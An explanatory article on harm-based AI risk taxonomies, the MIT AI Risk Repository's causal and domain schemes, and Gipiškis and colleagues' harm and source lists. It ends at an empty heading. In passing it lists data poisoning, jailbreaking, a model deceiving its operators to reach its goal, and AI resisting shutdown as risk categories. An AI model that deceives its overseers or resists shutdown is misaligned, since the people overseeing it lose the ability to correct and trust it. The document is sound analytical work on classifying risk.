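# Harm-based AI risk taxonomies and their link to security controls

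## Harms, causes, vulnerabilities and controls

The main categories of a harm-based AI risk taxonomy are kinds of damage, such as lost privacy, physical injury, fraud or discrimination. Researchers and public bodies use these taxonomies to sort the risks AI systems pose and the incidents in which they have already hurt someone. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for instance, sorts risks by domain and separately by cause. Security engineers often sort the same material by attacker, weakness or target. They choose security controls, the safeguards that stop an attack or limit its effects. How much a list of harms helps them depends on how harms connect to causes, a connection that several professions describe in their own, overlapping terms.

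### The basic terms

Harm is damage or loss that people, organisations, property, society or the environment actually suffer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, uses a similar definition and includes gradual social changes as well as single events. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories.

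*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "harm" more loosely, for both damage that has happened and damage that might happen. It is clearer to call possible damage a risk. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51.

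A risk source is anything that can give rise to harm, alone or in combination. It may be technical, such as a biased dataset, or it may be a person's action or failure to act. Gipiškis and colleagues add that a flawed safeguard can also be a risk source. Many engineers use the word "hazard" instead, as do Touzet and colleagues, who insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks, because a capability score doesn't show who would use the capability, against whom, or with what result. The OECD, however, defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term can mean a dangerous ability in one document and a near miss in another.

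A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computer security guidance for federal agencies, has more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Many describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger, while one is just "the inability to withstand adversity".

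From here on, a threat means a possible deliberate act against a system by someone with a goal. Most of the definitions in NIST's entry for *threat* are broader, covering any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats. The narrower sense is useful because it gives cases involving an adversary their own word.

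The mechanism is the specific sequence of events by which a risk source leads to a harm. Touzet and colleagues call it a scenario and want analysts to lay out each causal step. NIST uses the term "threat scenario" for a set of events, in time order, that ends in damage.

A mitigation is any technical, organisational or legal measure that lowers a risk. Gipiškis and colleagues call this a "risk management measure", and their examples include documenting how a developer collected a dataset and publishing rules on acceptable use. A security control is one kind of mitigation. NIST's entry for *security control* mostly describes safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These safeguards keep unauthorised people from seeing information, prevent tampering, and ensure that people who need the information can get it.

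### From source to harm

A café that sells peanut cake and plain cake shows how these terms fit into a chain. The peanuts are the risk source. A cook cuts the peanut cake and then the plain cake with the same knife, and a waiter serves the plain slice to a customer with a peanut allergy. That sequence is the mechanism, and the allergic reaction is the harm. Nobody checks what gets onto the plain cake, which is a vulnerability even if no one ever exploits it. A person who might deliberately put peanut butter on the plain cake would be a threat.

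The café can step in at four points:

- On the source, it can stop selling peanut cake.
- Along the path, it can keep a separate knife for each cake.
- At the output, the waiter can ask about allergies before handing over the slice.
- After the harm has begun, staff can use an adrenaline injector and call an ambulance.

Controls for an AI system can apply to the training data or the model, to the steps between the model and its use, or to an answer or action just before it takes effect. They can also repair damage afterwards. NIST similarly describes some security controls as protecting against unauthorised behaviour, some as detecting and limiting damage, and some as restoring what an organisation has lost.

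Safety engineers often draw the chain as a bow tie. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied developers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Each developer chose a risk they had tried to mitigate and put it at the centre, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. They then added preventive controls, which keep a cause from producing the risk, and controls that reduce the impact or help with recovery.

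An analyst can work along the chain in either direction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a forward analysis that starts from a system's knowledge or capabilities, and a backward analysis that starts from the area of life that would be harmed. A harm-based taxonomy suits the backward analysis because it lists the harms at the end of the chain, and the analyst then works out what could lead to them.

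The same outcome can also have several possible causes. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. An attacker may be able to reach one vulnerability only after exploiting another, so NIST considers it more useful to study how a set of weaknesses works together than to study each one alone.

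### Four ways to organise a list of threats

Anyone compiling a list of AI threats has to choose which part of the chain from cause to harm to organize it by. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) sorts existing public sources into those about adversaries, those about vulnerabilities, and those about incidents and the harm they did. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues for a fourth arrangement, by asset, meaning anything of value that needs protection.

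A hypothetical case shows the difference. A bank trains a model on past loan records to decide who gets credit. Before training, someone gets into the records and changes them so that borrowers from one ethnic group who repaid in full appear to have defaulted. The trained model begins to reject applicants from that group. Security researchers call this tampering data poisoning. It works because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain, developers do not write a model's decision rules themselves. Training derives the rules from data, so a person who can change the data can influence the model.

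| Heading of the list | Entry for the loan case | Question the list suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A person who wants to distort the bank's lending and uses data poisoning to do it | Who might attack, and how would they go about it? |
| Vulnerability | Loan records that an unauthorised person can change without anyone noticing | What does the bank need to repair? |
| Asset | The training dataset and, through it, the model | What needs protection, and what else depends on it? |
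| Harm | Discrimination, and loss of access to credit | Who got hurt, and how badly? |

Lists organised by attackers' goals and methods are the most familiar kind in computer security. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE, describes the steps and techniques of attacks on AI systems. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) starts from 19 attacker goals and divides them into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Such a list helps a defender rehearse an attack or recognise one in progress, but it is harder to use when nobody knows what the attacker wanted. The person who altered the loan records might have meant to hurt the applicants or to deprive the bank of good customers, and the records would look the same in both cases.

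For vulnerabilities, Krawczyk and colleagues point to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection in which they count 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. AVID's classification puts data poisoning under "security" and unfairness between groups under "ethics". The loan case belongs in both categories, because someone poisoned the data and the model then treated groups unfairly. Neither category identifies the weak access rules that the bank would have to fix.

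The asset-based approach tracks dependencies more systematically. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, the details or explanations accompanying outputs, datasets, model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), validation or monitoring criteria, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (settings developers choose, such as the learning rate). For each asset, the analyst records how much an attacker could read or change. Control over one asset also gives some control, usually weaker, over the assets that depend on it. For instance, full control of the training data lets an attacker influence the model but not set its parameters directly. The method also identifies specific constraints. Training normally only needs to read the dataset, so the bank could deny its training software permission to alter the records,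 although this would not stop an intruder who reached them by another route.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel argue that their approach scales better than a catalogue of attacks. The defender examines the product once to map its assets, then checks each new attack against the map instead of examining the whole product again. The saving is plausible, but the method still needs a catalogue, because its second phase compares the map with a knowledge base of known attacks, which someone has to write and keep up to date.

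Of the four kinds of list, only lists by harm focus on the rejected applicants. In the classification proposed by Gipiškis and colleagues, the loan case would fall under discrimination and bias, within a wider group of legal and rights-related harms. The applicants' lost credit could also count as economic harm. Classifying the case by harm helps a bank or a regulator decide how serious it is and whom to compensate, and the classification still applies if nobody finds out how the records changed.

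The choice of heading also affects which risks an analyst notices. NIST recognises three starting points for a risk assessment: threats, vulnerabilities, and assets together with impacts. In the third, the analyst identifies the critical assets and the consequences of concern, then looks for events that could lead to those consequences. All three should cover the same factors in a different order, but NIST warns that the choice can bias the result so that some risks go unnoticed, and it recommends a second pass from another starting point. The loan case shows why AI complicates NIST's pairing of asset and impact. The bank owns the asset, but much of the harm falls on people who have never had access to the dataset and may not know that it exists.

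Some newer classifications allow a threat to appear under more than one heading. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) labels each threat to an AI agent by the parts of the system it affects, the boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels of each kind. The labels do not record the order of events, so an analyst must still reconstruct how the threat works.

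### Safety and security

Safety deals mainly with unintended harm from a system, and security with deliberate acts by an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent and give the example of a message sent over a noisy channel. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to see whether noise has corrupted anything. This safety measure fails against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Security requires a code that depends on a secret key the adversary does not have.

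On this definition, the poisoned loan records are a security failure. If the bank's own loan officers had produced equally skewed records through years of prejudice, the resulting model would be a safety failure. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of failure can lead to the other. For example, an attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, and an attacker can exploit a known bias in a model.

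Other authors draw the boundary between safety and security differently. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety, and that some researchers count resistance to attacks as a safety problem. NIST defines information security risk by the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, so a power cut can be a security matter even without an adversary. The version of AVID that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce lists safety under "performance", alongside accuracy and data quality.

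The disagreement extends to the names of methods. "Threat modelling" is the usual security term for working out how an attack could unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "risk modelling" instead, on the grounds that the older term implies a threat actor and some AI risks have none. Touzet and colleagues keep both terms and treat threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm.

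One argument for harm-based taxonomies is that they cover safety and security concerns together, because people can suffer the same loss from an accident as from an attack. An argument against relying on them is that engineers cannot tell from a harm category which technical countermeasure to use.

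## The MIT AI Risk Repository and its two taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks drawn from published classifications. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's FutureTech group and the University of Queensland maintain it. They collect the classifications, extract each risk, and label it by cause, using the Causal Taxonomy, and by subject, using the Domain Taxonomy.

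The database keeps growing, so its figures depend on the version. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from August 2024, presented 777 risks from 43 documents. The 2025 revision of that preprint had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The journal *Patterns* published a further version in March 2026, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), with 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

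### Finding the documents

The repository began as a systematic review, a literature survey with search and selection rules fixed in advance. The team registered its rules in April 2024. It looked for documents that covered more than one industry and location, and whose main purpose was to propose a classification of AI risks. It defined "AI risk" broadly, using the Society for Risk Analysis's phrase "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" in connection with developing or deploying AI. This definition, unlike the one safety engineers use, does not mention probability or severity.

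On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search found 17,288 records.

The team did not read every record. Two members labelled a random sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program called ASReview used their labels to rank the remaining records by likely relevance. They read down the list until they had met several conditions, including that the last fifty records they read were all irrelevant. At that point, one of the four papers they already knew to be essential was still several thousand places further down, which they attributed to a software bug. They switched to another ranking model and found the missing paper within the first two records.

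The team also checked the works that each selected document cites and the works that cite it, and asked experts what was missing. This produced the 43 documents of the first version. The other 31 documents in the 2026 version came from recommendations, not from a new search. The team accepted 22 of the 44 suggestions it received between May 2024 and March 2025, and nine of the 78 it received between March and December 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists those nine, including a UK government paper on the most advanced AI models, a MITRE report that draws on 135 chatbot incidents, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

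The repository's search and selection rules leave a gap in its coverage of security risks. The search terms did not include "threat", "attack" or "vulnerability". The team also excluded documents about a single category of risk, a rule it added after registering the others. This rule would probably exclude a catalogue that contains only attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS. Security risks therefore enter the database mainly through general surveys that also discuss bias, job losses and many other risks.

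### Copying out the risks

Five team members entered the risks into a spreadsheet, with each document's own name for the risk, its description and the page number. They tried to record what each document said without interpreting it. This makes each entry easy to check, but it carries disagreements between the documents into the database.

One of those disagreements is over the definition of risk. By the team's count in the 2026 version, only twelve of the 74 documents define the word. Gipiškis and colleagues use the safety engineer's definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in a 2022 paper on extreme risks, define risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Steimers and Schneider, also in 2022, define it as "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", which need not involve harm to anyone. Another 32 documents do not explain in detail how their authors arrived at their categories.

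### Why there are two taxonomies

The team had hoped to combine all the risks into a single classification, but comparing them showed that the documents classified different things. Some covered causes (how, when or why a risk arises), with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others covered specific hazards and harms, such as misuse or noisy training data, without exploring their causes.

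Neither kind of classification could include the other. A heading as broad as "by mistake" would group a leaked medical record with a car crash, so a reader would learn little about either. But a list of specific harms has no obvious place for a general cause such as "diffusion of responsibility", where so many people share a task that nobody feels accountable for it.

Slattery and colleagues therefore built two taxonomies and classified each risk under both. The Causal Taxonomy describes how the chain from risk source to harm begins. The Domain Taxonomy is closer to the harm end, though whether all its domains are harms is debatable.

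### Building a taxonomy from an existing one

For both taxonomies the team used "best-fit framework synthesis", a method from health research. It has four steps:

1. Choose an existing classification that comes close to what is needed.
2. Sort a sample of the collected risks into its categories.
3. Look for themes among the risks that do not fit, and add, redefine or rearrange categories to make room for them.
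4. Sort more risks with the new version, and repeat until all the relevant risks have a place.

Starting from an existing classification is faster than grouping hundreds of risks from scratch. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting classification influences how risks are grouped, and that a different one might have produced different categories.

#### The starting point for causes

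The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a table by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he surveyed the ways an AI system could become dangerous and judged that the self-aware robot of films that rebels against humanity was probably the least likely.

The table has two rows, for systems that become dangerous before deployment and after it. Its four columns give the cause: deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, or the system itself, as when it keeps improving itself until it is dangerous. The eight resulting pathways are labelled A to H. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under Path B, because the cause is deliberate and the model is already in use. The repository team chose the 2016 version of this work because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough for others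 to apply them.

The repository adopted Yampolskiy's table, which does not rank the pathways. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that Yampolskiy aimed to cover every path to a dangerous system, however likely or damaging, and did not address the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Yampolskiy does offer a ranking, with AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, but the repository did not include that ranking.

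The table's columns mixed two questions, where the danger comes from and whether anybody intends it, so the team had to separate them before anyone could code with the table. Three coders then tried the result on a set of risks. They found the label "cause" too vague, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of the cause, and replaced it with "actor", which became "entity" in the final version. They had used "environment", then a type of intent, only when a risk had no actor, so they moved it out of intent. One document mentioned aliens, which gave the coders a reason to want a category for actors that were neither human nor AI. The categories stopped changing after three rounds.

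#### The starting point for domains

The team started its domain taxonomy from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), a conference paper by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That paper followed a longer report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor, Rauh and colleagues, 2021), written to identify risks early enough for people to act on them. By November 2025, the report was the most cited document in the repository.

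The 2022 paper has six areas of risk:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

The team tested these areas on the 777 risks of the first version, in batches of 100, 100 and 577. Most of the risks that did not fit were about security vulnerabilities and attacks, failures and limitations of AI systems, or developers competing with each other and governments failing to regulate them.

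Weidinger and colleagues' scheme includes malicious uses, in which an attacker uses a model to harm someone else, for example by having it write a scam email. It has no area for security, which would cover attacks on the model itself. The intruder in the earlier example made such an attack by altering the bank's loan records, which the model used as data.

The team put attacks on AI systems together with privacy in a domain called "Privacy & security". It added competition and governance failure to the socioeconomic domain, and created a seventh domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. The team coded the 2022 paper as containing risks from only 13 of the 24 subdomains, which shows how much the team added.

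### Entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy has three variables, and each risk gets exactly one value per variable. Every variable includes the value "other", which covers risks that fit neither main value, risks that fit both, and risks that the document describes too vaguely to classify.

**Entity** is who or what the document presents as the main cause of the risk. The value is "human" when the risk comes from a person's decision or action, such as choosing poor training data or misusing a system, and "AI" when it comes from the system's own decision or action, such as producing harmful content. The team's example of "other" is a warning that the complex software tools behind language models could expose the models to threats, since either people or AI might exploit the tools.

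**Intent** is "intentional" when the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "unintentional" when it is an unexpected one. The goal may be an AI system's, so the risk from a model that deceives its operators to achieve its goal counts as intentional. An intentional risk need not involve malice. For example, a company that replaces staff with software to save on wages expects people to lose their jobs, but it is not attacking anyone. The intent variable therefore differs from the distinction Lin and colleagues make between safety and security, which depends on whether there is an adversary.

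**Timing** is "pre-deployment" when the risk arises before the system is in use and "post-deployment" when it arises afterwards. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean use by end users and not just by developers. Energy consumption is "other" because it begins in training and continues for as long as people use the model. Timing refers to the risk and not to the eventual harm, so the team classes bad code that leaves a model vulnerable as pre-deployment, even though an attacker might not exploit it until much later.

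### The seven domains

In the 2026 version, the Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains, in short form |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy & security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
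| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
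| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The first domain includes unfair discrimination, such as a model wrongly turning down loan applicants from one ethnic group, and unequal performance, such as a model working badly in languages that were rare in its training data. It also includes toxic content, such as hate speech, pornography and encouragement to break the law.

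The privacy subdomain covers correct inferences as well as leaks. A model may infer something sensitive about a person from patterns in what that person has typed, even if the fact was not in its training data. The subdomain also includes trade secrets. The team's example is Samsung employees who disclosed confidential material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for help with code.

The subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks is very broad. It covers weaknesses in programming tools and graphics processors, data poisoning, attempts to extract a model's data, and "jailbreaking" (writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

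The domain taxonomy separates misinformation from disinformation by intent. The third domain covers false claims that a chatbot makes up, while the fourth covers propagandists who deliberately use a chatbot to spread falsehoods. The fourth also covers criminals who use AI to write malware, clone the voice of a victim's relative or create sexual images of someone without consent.

The fifth domain covers how people relate to AI systems. One risk is overreliance, for example when someone in a mental health crisis turns to a chatbot they have come to trust and receives dangerous advice. Another is loss of agency, which is more gradual and happens as people or organisations hand over so many decisions that they can no longer easily take them back.

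The sixth domain combines effects on society, such as job losses and data centres' electricity use, with conditions that make other harms more likely. One such condition is competitive dynamics, in which developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead of their rivals.

The seventh domain ranges from ordinary malfunctions to AI systems that resist shutdown, and includes the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can feel. It also covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. In one experiment the team cites, driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. All the models had the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

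Security risks are spread across several domains. Attacks on AI systems are mostly in the second domain, attacks that use AI systems are in the fourth, and a model's skill at hacking is a dangerous capability in the seventh. Inputs that an attacker has designed to confuse a model could go in two places, since the team mentions them under both security attacks and lack of robustness. Subdomains are safer to cite by name than by number, because the numbering varies between sources. In the 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public web page for the project, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has them the other way round.

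### Three risks in both taxonomies

Applying the published definitions to three risks gives these labels:

| Risk as a document might describe it | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine, and a user who follows it falls ill | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | False or misleading information |
| A terrorist uses an AI model to help design a biological weapon | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
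| An intruder alters a bank's loan records before the bank trains a model on them | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |

The labels in the third row depend heavily on wording. If another document described the same case as "the bank's model rejects applicants from one ethnic group", all four labels would change. The entity would become AI, the timing post-deployment and the subdomain unfair discrimination. The intent would become "other" because the sentence does not specify it.

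Two of the team's rules produce this result. Coders classify each risk as the document presents it, even where they might suspect a different cause. They also assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, although Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks belong in several.

### What the documents discuss

In the 2026 version, the team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Of the risks coded by cause, 42% had AI as the entity, 38% had humans and 20% were "other". For intent, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional and 30% were "other". For timing, 62% were post-deployment, 13% were pre-deployment and 25% were "other".

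The most common combination, at 18% of the risks, was deliberate human acts after deployment, which are mostly what people call misuse. The second most common, at 14%, was unintended results of an AI system's actions after deployment, which are roughly malfunctions.

By domain, AI system safety had the largest share of risks in the 2026 version:

| Domain | Share of coded risks | Share of documents with at least one such risk |
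|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | 26% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 19% | 77% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Discrimination & toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy & security | 13% | 67% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |

Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems accounted for 7% of the risks and appeared in 34% of the documents. About two-thirds of these general classifications therefore contain no risk that the team placed in this category.

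All these figures count what documents discuss, not how often harm happens. Each entry in the database is a category taken from a document. One document added in December 2025 draws its categories from 499 reported incidents, but each category counts once, the same as a category for something that has never occurred.

The shares also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. In the 2026 version, lack of transparency and multi-agent risks each have 3% of the entries, but 30% of the documents discuss transparency and only 7% discuss multi-agent risks. A few documents that split a topic into many parts, such as a long 2025 report on multi-agent risks, can give it as many entries as a topic that many documents mention briefly.

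Adding documents can change the results considerably. The figures for 2024 in this table come from Kobie, in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, and the rest from Slattery and colleagues:

| Label | August 2024 (777 risks) | 2025 preprint (1,612 risks) | 2026 version (1,725 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| Entity: human | 34% | 39% | 38% |
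| Timing: pre-deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Timing: post-deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |

The share of risks attributed to AI fell by ten percentage points between the first two versions because the team added 22 documents with somewhat different descriptions of risk. The drop does not mean that AI systems had become less likely to cause harm.

Slattery and colleagues sometimes draw conclusions that the shares can't support. In the 2026 version, they suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and risks attributed to AI through technical standards. But they also say that many risks presented as being about AI require a person to act differently. They explain part of the problem in the 2025 preprint. An author may hold developers responsible for a biased system but write "the model generates", and the coder then has to record AI as the entity.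 A regulator who followed the labels would therefore sometimes set a technical standard when the problem was the developers' conduct.

The counts are more useful for finding gaps. No document in the 2026 version covers all 24 subdomains. Documents cover eight on average, and the broadest, the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20. A company that relies on one published list will therefore probably overlook whole types of risk, which is a good reason to follow the team's recommendation and use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design. The checklist prompts people to consider a risk, but according to the 2025 preprint, the repository has no criteria for deciding whether a particular system poses it.

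### The limits its authors admit

One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, with discussion when a case seemed to need it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people do each task independently would reduce errors and bias. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records when selecting documents, but the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would give the same risk the same labels. Until someone tests this, small differences between the shares deserve little weight.

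The database also does not record how likely a risk is, how severe the harm would be, or how one risk affects another. Each risk takes up one row, whether it is a minor annoyance or a possible catastrophe. The same group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, now publishes expert opinion on which risks would cause the most severe harm, but this is separate from the repository's coding.

The causal variables also simplify how risks arise. Many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, such as when a doctor accepts a model's wrong diagnosis without checking it, but the coder must choose the human, the AI or "other" as the cause. Developers also retrain and update models that are already in use, so the line between before and after deployment is often unclear. In the 2025 preprint, the team suggests that several stages might work better than two.

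The choice of sources also limits the repository. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, such as healthcare, or one country. It advises people who work in a narrow field to consult that field's own taxonomies.

The 2025 preprint lists several variables that the taxonomies do not record. The most important for security engineers is the threat vector, for which the team gives biology and cyber as examples. The taxonomies also omit the type of AI system, whether it is open or closed source, and the type of harm, such as death or economic loss. An engineer who filters the 2026 database for security vulnerabilities and attacks would get roughly a hundred entries, each with a quotation and a page reference. The causal labels would separate attacks during development from attacks on a system in use, but would not identify the component under attack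 or the access the attacker needs. MIT keeps its list of mitigations in a different database.

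## How to tell a harm from a cause of harm

Several of MIT's 24 subdomains describe things that may never damage anyone. For example, a model can have a security vulnerability for years without any attacker finding it. Harm is damage that has actually happened, so a category describes a risk source if it could be true of a system while nobody is worse off, and a harm if it couldn't.

Peanuts could sit in a café's kitchen for a week without making anyone ill, so they are a source of harm. An allergic reaction is a harm because it can't happen without someone suffering it. "Someone" here includes everything that can suffer harm, not just people.

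### Sorting the MIT subdomains

The table applies the test to five subdomains, using the descriptions that Slattery and colleagues give in the 2026 version.

| Subdomain | A case in which nobody is yet worse off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | A model has memorised a patient's address but has never revealed it | Mostly a harm, but the description includes a source |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | An attacker could steal a model, but nobody has tried | Source |
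| 6.5 Governance failure | A country has no rules for medical chatbots, and the ones in use there work well | Source |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | None, if damage to the environment counts | Harm |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | A driving model fails in fog but has never left the laboratory | Source |

Privacy is a borderline case because its description covers several steps, from memorising personal data to revealing it. Memorising an address harms no one. If a chatbot then gives the address to a stranger, the person who lives there has lost some privacy, even if the stranger does nothing with it. Someone who values privacy only as protection against things like identity theft would call both the memorising and the leak causes of harm, but lists of harms usually count the leak itself as a harm.

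The security subdomain also covers more than one step from cause to harm. Even an attack can fail and leave nobody worse off. But the description also mentions data breaches and unsafe behaviour that result from an attack, and a breach does leave someone worse off.

Lack of robustness is a clearer example of a cause of harm. Slattery and colleagues give four reasons why a system might fail: it lacks a skill, it operates in conditions that its training did not cover, it can't handle unusual inputs, or its designers made a mistake. All four are facts about the system. Harm occurs only if someone relies on the system, such as a patient who waits too long for treatment because a hospital's model ranked the cases badly.

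Governance failure is harder to classify as a harm or a cause of harm when someone has already been hurt. Slattery and colleagues point out that unclear liability can leave people without recourse after an AI system harms them. Losing the chance of compensation is itself a loss, but it follows an injury that something else caused.

Environmental harm is named as a harm, but the examples in its description, such as data centres' energy consumption, are causes of harm. The damage from that consumption depends on how the electricity is generated. It is also hard to connect one data centre's emissions to a particular flood or drought, so the harm may be real even if nobody can say where it happened.

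Other subdomains describe human acts, which may not lead to harm. A criminal can send ten thousand AI-written scam emails that fool nobody, and a state can build a weapon it never uses. The false information subdomain covers a sequence in which a model produces a false statement, a person believes it, and the person may then make a decision that hurts them.

On a strict reading, at least eight of the 24 subdomains describe sources of harm. They are security vulnerabilities and attacks, competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, and multi-agent risks. The last five belong to the AI system safety domain, which has the largest share of entries in the database. That domain's remaining subdomain, AI welfare and rights, describes a harm only if an AI system can itself be worse off.

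### Separate lists for harms and sources

Gipiškis and colleagues argue that the repository's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect, because some domains, such as the one for AI system safety, failures and limitations, can also be causes. They propose one taxonomy that contains only harms and another that describes risk sources.

The harm taxonomy has two categories. Direct harms come from what an AI system produces or does. Negative externalities are indirect harms, mostly from the resources needed to build and run AI.

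| Harm domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct: system and operational | Cyberattacks; failures in financial markets, critical infrastructure or transport; autonomous weapons |
| Direct: content safety | Violence and extremism; hate; sexual content; harm to children; self-harm; dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons |
| Direct: societal | Political use; economic harm; deception, such as fraud; manipulation, such as deepfakes |
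| Direct: legal and rights-related | Discrimination and bias; privacy; criminal activities |
| Externality: making hardware | Environmental damage from using natural resources; exploitation of workers |
| Externality: running hardware | Environmental damage from energy use |
| Externality: other | Inequality; conflict between countries over an imbalance of power |

The second taxonomy describes a risk source along five dimensions:

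- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or partially intentional.
- **Entity:** a human, an AI system or a combination of the two.
- **Failure dynamics:** an isolated failure or a system failure. In an isolated failure, the harm matches the fault, as when a model that makes false statements misinforms people. In a system failure, the parts may all work as intended but interact badly. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between trading programs helped to cause a brief collapse in share prices.
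- **Technical attributes:** a capability or an inadequacy. A model that can design a new biological weapon is dangerous because of what it can do, while a self-driving car that doesn't recognise an obstacle is dangerous because of what it can't. Capabilities may be inherent or come from external tools. Inadequacies may come from poor data, poor training or a badly chosen reward.
- **Stage:** before or after deployment.

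Intent, entity and stage closely resemble MIT's Causal Taxonomy, but the other two dimensions describe in more detail how a system fails. Gipiškis and colleagues also use the dimensions to suggest mitigations, such as acceptable-use rules and customer identity checks for intentional misuse, and better training data for technical failures.

With two lists, an analyst can record both the harm and its cause in the bank's loan case, whereas MIT's coders have to pick one subdomain. Besides the discrimination, the analyst would record a person who acted intentionally before deployment, and an inadequacy caused by biased data. But the analyst still can't record facts that a document leaves out, such as who changed the records.

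Some entries on the harm list also fail the test. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous, but they leave nobody worse off until someone acts on them. Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and political use don't always cause damage. Gipiškis and colleagues took most of the direct harms from two existing lists of AI risks, which may be why their list includes some sources of harm.

#### The case for a mixed list

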